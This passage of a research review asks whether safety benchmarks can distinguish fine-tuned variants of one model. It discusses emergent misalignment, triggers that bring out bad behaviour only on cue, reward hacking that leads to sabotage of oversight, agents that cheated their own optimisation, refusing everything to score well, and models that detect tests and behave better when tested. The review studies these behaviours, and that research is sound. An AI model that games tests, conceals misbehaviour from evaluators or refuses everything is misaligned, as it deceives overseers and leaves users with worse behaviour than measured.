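where c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time but claims to be only 70% sure of each answer. It scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is worse, although its confidence is perfectly accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. But if two variants are both right 60% of the time and each gives all its answers the same confidence, the second term is 0.24 for both, and any gap between them comes from how well they judge their own knowledge.

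A strong overall correlation can also hide the opposite relationship among variants of the same base model. Here are invented scores for two variants of each of three base models.

| Base model | Variant A: capability, honesty | Variant B: capability, honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 18, 35 | 22, 25 |
| Medium | 48, 65 | 52, 55 |
| Large | 78, 95 | 82, 85 |

The Spearman correlation over all six models is 0.83, about the same as for TruthfulQA in the 2024 study. Yet in every pair, the more capable variant is less honest. This is the one difference that fine-tuning made, and the correlation hides it by making the honesty test look like only a capability test.

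In the scores that Feuer and colleagues published for six variants of Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and world knowledge is −0.6, whereas the 2024 study found strong positive correlations between preference scores and capability. Six variants are too few to establish a negative relationship, especially since three of them are DPO-trained versions of the other three. But the scores don't support the idea that Arena-Hard ranks these variants by knowledge.

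The two 70B Llama models in the table above are another example. Meta apparently built both on the same base, and they are 3.3 points apart on GPQA, but their AgentHarm scores are 0.78 and 0.39. AgentHarm has only 44 tasks here, so the unpaired standard error of that gap could be as much as 0.1, but that is far too small to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that, within six companies' model ranges, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training). Those ranges mix models of different sizes, so they are only a step towards comparing variants of one base.

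A proper comparison would start with perhaps 30 variants of each of several base models, made with different data and methods. Researchers could then fit

S = a + βC + e,

where S is a variant's safety score, C is its capability, and a is a constant for each base model that absorbs whatever its variants have in common. The slope β would show whether more capable variants of the same base get higher safety scores.

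The researchers would also need at least two tests of each property in different formats, such as a multiple-choice test of honesty and a graded conversation. Scores on the two honesty tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with capability scores or with scores on tests of other properties in the same format. Checking this requires precise scores. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measured score has a standard error of 2, two tests of exactly the same property have an expected correlation of only 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5.

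Some variants should be given training meant to change only one property. Extra training in mathematics should raise capability but leave a valid honesty score roughly unchanged, while training a model to flatter users should lower its honesty score without changing its MMLU score much. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar check: steering a model towards different personality traits to see whether its safety score changes while its capability stays the same. A score that changes in this way must reflect more than competence, though not necessarily honesty. The last step would therefore be to compare the scores with the variants' behaviour in realistic conversations that were not used in the tests.

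### One alignment score or several tests

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and argues that a model's capability, the robustness of its behavior and its developer's disclosures should be reported separately, not collapsed into a single safety score. Averaging can mislead even within a test of refusals. Suppose variant A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while variant B refuses 80% and 22%. If the test gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, both variants score 79. Yet a hospital that needs answers about drug doses and a company that runs a chatbot for children would probably choose different variants.

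A combined score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single underlying property. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not rise and fall together. Doctors still find the total useful. An alignment index could work the same way if its users agreed on what to include and how much each part should count. At present they don't, and the right weights depend on what the model is for.

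Separate scores also allow selective reporting, because a developer with twenty results can advertise only the best three. Publishing all of them would help, as would setting a minimum score for each kind of failure, so that a high score for politeness couldn't offset deceiving users. Developers would still have to choose between models, but they could see the trade-offs.

An imperfect test of a single failure can still help compare variants. A sycophancy test that covers only factual questions can show that one variant gives in to users far more often than another, as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of alignment in general. But each safety test needs a companion test of usefulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, and an agent that refused every task might do very well on many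 of them.

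## Does good behaviour on a benchmark carry over to other situations?

No benchmark covers every situation in which a model will be used. Someone who picks a fine-tuned variant for its good safety score therefore assumes that it will behave as well outside the test as in it. Several fine-tuning experiments show that this assumption can be badly wrong. It was much more accurate in a recent study where developers optimised for several different tests of the same failure at once.

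### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, paired with code that had security holes and no warning about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general.

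Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests, and the other from the same insecure code, except that the users in its training data had asked for it, for instance to teach a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests bad intent, and the model may have learned the intent along with the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from inside a model.

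A standard benchmark can register such a change without showing how serious it is. The insecure-code variant's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers to open questions rose from 0 to 40.7%. Its honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs, fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%. A reader who saw only the MASK scores would conclude that the model had become somewhat less honest, but would be unlikely to guess how often its answers were misaligned.

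The effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Variants trained on either kind of wrong answer showed misalignment on a set of 44 unrelated prompts, while variants trained on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment, and a developer checking the data is less likely to notice them.

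However, the size of the effect varies a lot. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training restores good behaviour. Most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before the training and r′ after it, the shift is

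(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes need care. The training method changed only some parts of Qwen's unusual architecture, and Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The team trained each combination only once.

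Most earlier studies report a single number, the share of misaligned answers to a short list of questions from Betley and colleagues. Across the 104 variants, this rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a fair guide to how much went wrong. However, it does not reliably show which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of variants with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, the original insecure-code data produced a rate of 0.00 on the short list but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

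### Misalignment that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether repairs of this kind remove the bad behaviour or only hide it. They asked the same questions with and without cues from the training data. One cue was a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table also includes the original result for comparison.

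| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With cues from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | About 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had asked for | About 0% | 7.1% |

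Mixing ordinary chats into the training data made the variants look almost perfectly aligned on plain questions, but with a coding cue they gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. Training on ordinary chats afterwards worked far better, although GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers. The last row shows that one of the original controls was more misaligned than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o version gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

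Mentioning a harmless topic can be enough to trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model matched the original on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to plain questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An evaluator who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to ask about fish, and people who download fine-tuned models often don't know what was in the training data.

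### Chat tests and agent tasks

Researchers chose the bad data in those experiments, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic's models learned to hack coding tasks and then also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research.

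Anthropic took models that had learned to reward hack and gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks in the worst case. This is probably because the safety training resembled the chat tests much more than the agent tasks. A developer who compared the models before and after safety training on chat tests alone would have concluded that the training had removed the misalignment.

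Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but it is less likely to associate hacking with being a bad assistant. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model learned to hack the tests and became broadly misaligned, while inoculation prompting kept its misalignment close to that of models that never hacked. But Jose and Stastny also mention another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment. How far the misalignment spreads depends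 on the model and the training.

Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model before the reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. Afterwards the model behaved as if it believed this, approving of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged in a debate. After it learned to hack, however, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 over four runs) than those of models that hadn't read the documents (0.25 to 0.36 over five runs). The documents had already made the model worse on one test before it learned to hack, but the difference remained when the team left that test out. Good results on a behavioural test may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will respond to further training, which many open models receive.

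### Optimising several benchmarks at once

The strongest evidence that good behaviour can carry over comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on one failure at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train on answers from a stronger model.

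Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n). Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 40% on each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 60% against 40%, but its geometric mean is only 20%, so the second scores higher. A method that closes none of the gap on one of the benchmarks scores zero. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

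A method also had to pass a capability check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. It failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, because drops of up to about 11 to 13 points can pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the method for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. A question-by-question comparison would probably have caught some of these losses. The check rules out a collapse in ability, as the team acknowledges, but some of the safer models were probably noticeably worse at following instructions.

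The team tested whether the improvements carried over by hiding one benchmark per failure from the agents. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of failure with different material. For deception, the agents optimised for parts of MASK, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in its data, the agents worked with text prompts, and the held-out test used a model acting as an agent with tools. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is better evidence of improvement than the agents' own scores, which are inflated because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

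For each failure, the team then took the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it in behavioural audits, where another AI invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns. The trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation. The team also used the methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains mostly persisted on the held-out benchmarks and in the audits. This shows that the training recipes carry over to larger models, though even those are small by current standards.

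Optimising for a single benchmark didn't work nearly as well. In one run, the agents' method closed 70.9% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark they optimised for. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. The team repeated this for jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, each optimising for a different benchmark. Every group improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted.

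Even with several benchmarks, the scores only partly predicted audit results. For two failures, the team audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' leaderboard. The audits scored behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
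| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle, rather than from the middle to the top. With only four methods per failure, this pattern could be partly chance. If it holds more generally, developers can use a benchmark to reject bad variants but not to pick the best of the good ones. The method that did best against deception still left plenty of it.

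The team excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or misled the AI reviewer that had to approve each method. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The count includes only cheating that the team's AI monitor detected, and the team notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

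### What well-characterised failures leave out

Researchers already knew about all ten failures in this study and had built several benchmarks for each. Emergent misalignment had no benchmarks when Betley and colleagues found it, because nobody had a reason to test whether a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazis. Agents optimising the existing benchmarks would therefore have had no measure of it to improve. Benchmarks can also miss rare failures, since one with 200 questions will usually not detect something that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

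The held-out tests were also fairly close to the tests the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests with the same underlying mechanism. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and didn't test whether training against one reduces the other. For power seeking, the held-out test used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised. The audits were more varied, but they too tested for the behaviour the training had targeted.

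Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Agents couldn't test 150 methods for such failures in a weekend, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability as a result. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap given what happened to Jose and Stastny's model.

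In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in audits covering all ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. This shows that the approach can work on a large commercial model, but it is weaker evidence that good behaviour carries over, because the agents were optimising the audit score itself.

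### From a model's score to a deployed system

Even if a model behaves consistently across tests, people use it as part of a larger system. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold around it and C is the context, including its users and whoever oversees it. They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes it ask about allergies and current medication before it recommends anything. The second is safer, but no test of the weights alone could distinguish the two. They therefore separate evidence about a model's training, its individual responses, its interactions with users and its deployment, and argue that a claim at one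 level needs evidence from that level.

Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, IFEval, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, on eight aspects of interaction, such as asking for missing information, keeping track of earlier turns and correcting misunderstandings. They gave each aspect 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured), and their agreement was high (0.87). None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only one received even a partial score for measuring whether users can steer how the model works.

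The audit's coding scheme comes from research on how people use computers, and a scheme built around deception or sabotage would have revealed different gaps. The audit also leaves out benchmarks such as AgentHarm and MACHIAVELLI, which test what a model does over many steps. It therefore gives a good account of what popular benchmarks measure about helping users, but its coverage of alignment testing as a whole is rather incomplete.

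Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the scaffold matters. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, for 180 conversations in total. Coders who didn't know which prompt had been used scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. The table shows the average scores for the 12 questions that left out important details.

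| Model | Default prompt | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instruction raised Claude's score to the maximum, left GPT-4o's unchanged and apparently lowered Llama's. Llama scored well above Claude under the default prompt but far below it with the instruction. Because this scaffold did not help every model equally, the ranking made without it did not hold when it was added.

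Each average covers only 12 questions, so Llama's decline could be partly noise. The GPT-4o result is also puzzling, because the paper includes an illustrative conversation, from outside the experiment, in which GPT-4o responds to this kind of instruction by stating its confidence, its assumptions and how to verify the answer. Claude's improvement is too large and consistent to be chance, since all 12 answers got full marks. But the three models come from different companies, and two variants of one base model might well respond more similarly to a scaffold.

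Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies still need benchmarks even though they monitor their deployed products, because clicks, retention and completed tasks measure the company's goals and not necessarily the user's. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which supports their argument. To address the objection that deployments differ too much for their results to be compared easily, they propose running every model in the same few standard scaffolds and reporting the scaffold and context along with the score. A simpler option for a hospital choosing between two variants would be to test both with its own instructions, tools and typical questions.

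## What if the model can tell it is being tested?

Dubiński and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt contains a cue from their training data. A model could also react to signs that a prompt comes from a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. If fine-tuning changes this awareness, the variant with the better safety score may behave worse with real users.

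Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model can detect a test, that its output mentions being tested, and that detecting the test changes its behavior. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Detecting a test and mentioning it

The simplest way to measure detection is to ask the model. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript of an alignment test and asked it to guess the conversation's purpose. It almost always guessed correctly. A model that called every transcript a test would do just as well, so evaluators also need ordinary conversations for comparison. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues included both kinds, and that leading models distinguished them well above chance. But a correct answer doesn't prove that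 a model recognised the test while taking it, because the question itself raises the possibility that the conversation was a test.

Developers often have an AI judge search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't mention. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only the remarks would have suggested that awareness had dropped.

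A third method is to look for awareness in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and used the result as a probe to score how test-like new prompts' activations were. In all six open models, at the best layer, the probe ranked a random MASK prompt as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But MASK prompts also differ from real conversations in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

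The probe's scores hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Their correlation with an AI judge's ratings stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than that of a random direction in the activations. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

Heidari and colleagues also compared training stages of two Olmo base models. The table shows how often the judge found any sign of awareness, however weak.

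| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base models, and it did so better after SFT. So fine-tuning can change both how well a model detects a test and how often it mentions being tested. The reasoning models also write more text before answering, which may explain part of the result in the last row.

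In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to measure awareness of being tested in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights, and found that it rose with model size along a power law.

High rates of test awareness have already led Anthropic to distrust its own tests. In October 2025, it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many more tests without saying so, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Anthropic again reported significant test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and said the model didn't always mention it.

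### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model can tell when it is taking a capability test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers.

For alignment, the best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same. A simple way is to add a line to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, in a quick test whose results the author calls very tentative. Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%, so the gap between the models doubled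 from 23 percentage points to 46.

Researchers can also raise or lower a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a direction, such as the one Heidari and colleagues found, to the model's activations while it writes. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models towards awareness made them carry out harmful tasks more often when the tasks were hypothetical. On tasks with real data, the effect differed between models. Steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks, while some other models carried them out more often when steered towards awareness.

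These differences may depend on what a model thinks the test measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks that the test is about the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that it is about the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning contained the remark about ability. Suppressing awareness without distinguishing the two kinds could therefore raise or lower compliance.

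Another approach is to edit the model's written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested. But Knecht and colleagues, as cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found at most small effects from adding or removing such remarks in open reasoning models. Awareness can have a large effect, but an evaluator can't assume the size or even the direction of that effect in a new model.

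Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 tries to count the cases in which awareness of being tested affects a choice. An investigator uses interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness to something the model did. By this measure, awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly complains that the card gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse. A reader can't use the 43% to correct the model's alignment scores without knowing the direction of the effect.

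### Two explanations for a better score

Suppose a variant recognises a share p of a benchmark's prompts as tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate u when it doesn't, so

misbehaviour on the benchmark = p·a + (1 − p)·u.

If the variant rarely mistakes users for evaluators, its rate in real use is about u. Fine-tuning that lowers u improves the benchmark score and benefits users. Fine-tuning can also improve the score without benefiting users, by lowering a, or by raising p when a is smaller than u.

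Here is an example with invented rates. Variant A misbehaves 8% of the time whether or not it recognises a test. Variant B recognises 90% of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on those, but otherwise misbehaves 20% of the time.

| Invented rates | Misbehaviour on the test | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 8% | 8% |
| Variant B | 2% | 20% |

B looks four times as safe as A on the test but is two and a half times as bad in use. B may simply have learned to respond cautiously when a prompt has the format of a safety benchmark, which doesn't require a plan to mislead.

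Discarding the answers in which B mentions a test would barely help. Of 1,000 prompts, B recognises 900 as tests and misbehaves on 20 of the other 100. If it mentions the test in only 90 of the 900 answers, the evaluator discards those and finds 20 failures among the remaining 910. The measured failure rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, still far below the 20% rate on prompts B doesn't recognise as tests.

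There is decent evidence that training changes both a model's awareness of being tested and its behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test, perhaps because both involve working out what someone expects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that training models on how evaluations work can make them score as safer, even when they never mention being tested. As Hobbhahn understands it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came mostly from its alignment fine-tuning.

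The same ambiguity affects published comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but it also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In an OpenAI test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. Both newer models may really be better behaved, but the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement would remain if neither model could recognise the tests.

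### The indistinguishability argument

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argued that a finite behavioural test can't distinguish an aligned model from one that only acts aligned under test. The argument has three premises:

1. An evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being in a test.
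3. Two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in others.

If two models give every reply with the same probability during a test, no result of the test can reveal which one the evaluator has. The probability of a transcript depends on the evaluator's messages and on how likely the model is to give each reply, so both models produce the same transcripts equally often. Any score calculated from those transcripts therefore has the same distribution for both models, however many times the evaluator runs the test.

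The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise, because a test can't separate two models that behave identically throughout it. The proof doesn't need the second premise, since a model that ignored every cue and misbehaved only on questions that weren't in the test would also pass.

Other sciences have the same problem. No finite drug trial can logically rule out the possibility that the drug works only on the patients in the trial. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the link to what philosophers of science call underdetermination, the problem that finite evidence always fits more than one theory. Researchers still learn from trials because they have good reasons to expect other patients to respond similarly. An evaluator who checks 3,000 random conversations from real use and finds no failures can also be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about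 0.1%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns certainty about a model's behaviour everywhere, not estimates of how often it fails. Santos-Grueiro explicitly denies that the result is a universal impossibility or that behavioural tests are uninformative.

The second premise explains why a sample of test results may not represent real use. A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. More laboratory tests would have given the same misleading result, but measurements on ordinary roads revealed the higher emissions.

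Santos-Grueiro demonstrates in two ways that such conditional behaviour is possible. In one, a simulated agent had to cross a grid containing lava. It took a safe path when it saw many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. On test layouts, which always had guardrails, it failed in 0.008% of runs, about as often as a reliably careful agent. In a new setting where guardrails appeared only half the time, it failed in 48.4% of runs, while the careful agent failed in 0.024%.

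For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to print one label when a system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model always printed the correct label with the exact prompts from training. In 2,880 cases with reworded prompts, it printed the correct label only 15.9% of the time and neither label two thirds of the time. An evaluator who tried a few rewordings would soon have noticed the problem. Both demonstrations had the conditional behaviour built in, so they don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning would produce it.

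### Realistic tests and replayed conversations

If a model can't distinguish a test from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro makes this precise with a bound:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest possible difference between how often a model does something in tests and in use. I is the information, in nats, that the available cues carry about which setting the model is in. Suppose the only cue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 60% of the time in both settings. Then I is about 0.020, so the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If the signal is right 55% of the time, the limit is about 10 points.

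This is a good argument for realistic tests, but it also implies that they must be very realistic. A model could have variant B's rates of 2% and 20% by misbehaving whenever it saw a cue that appears in 2% of tests and 20% of real conversations. On an even mix of the two, a model using that cue to guess whether it was being tested would be right only 59% of the time. For a rare but catastrophic failure, even a difference of 0.1 percentage points could matter, and ruling that out by making tests realistic would require a nearly perfect imitation of real use.

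The 2025 workshop paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Adding realistic detail may not be the best way to reduce a model's awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness.

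Evaluators can also replay real conversations, giving a new model the messages that users sent to an older one. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol partly on challenging requests from production, and Astra responded more safely. Real requests avoid the artificial wording of invented ones. However, challenging requests aren't a random sample, so they can't show the failure rate in ordinary use. The earlier replies in a replayed conversation also come from another model, and the user might have written different messages in response to the new one. Agent tasks are even harder to replay because the evaluator has to simulate every file, website and person that the model might affect.

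Evaluators could examine a model's internal activations to detect awareness of testing that it doesn't mention, or change them to suppress that awareness during a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which label kinds of data, to its code more often in tests than in deployment. They then made it behave in tests as it would in deployment by steering it, which means adding a direction to its activations. They took the direction from the model before this training, so an evaluator might be able to take one from a base model and apply it to several variants. But type hints are a harmless behaviour that the team chose, and steering might not work as well on behaviour that evaluators don't know about.

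Detecting unspoken awareness is less promising so far. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. Three families of internal measurement, including ten probes, failed to predict the symbol reliably. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, although the original model mentioned being tested in its reasoning for about 14% of HarmBench prompts. It also appeared in 14.8% of answers to real conversations, some of which probably look like tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

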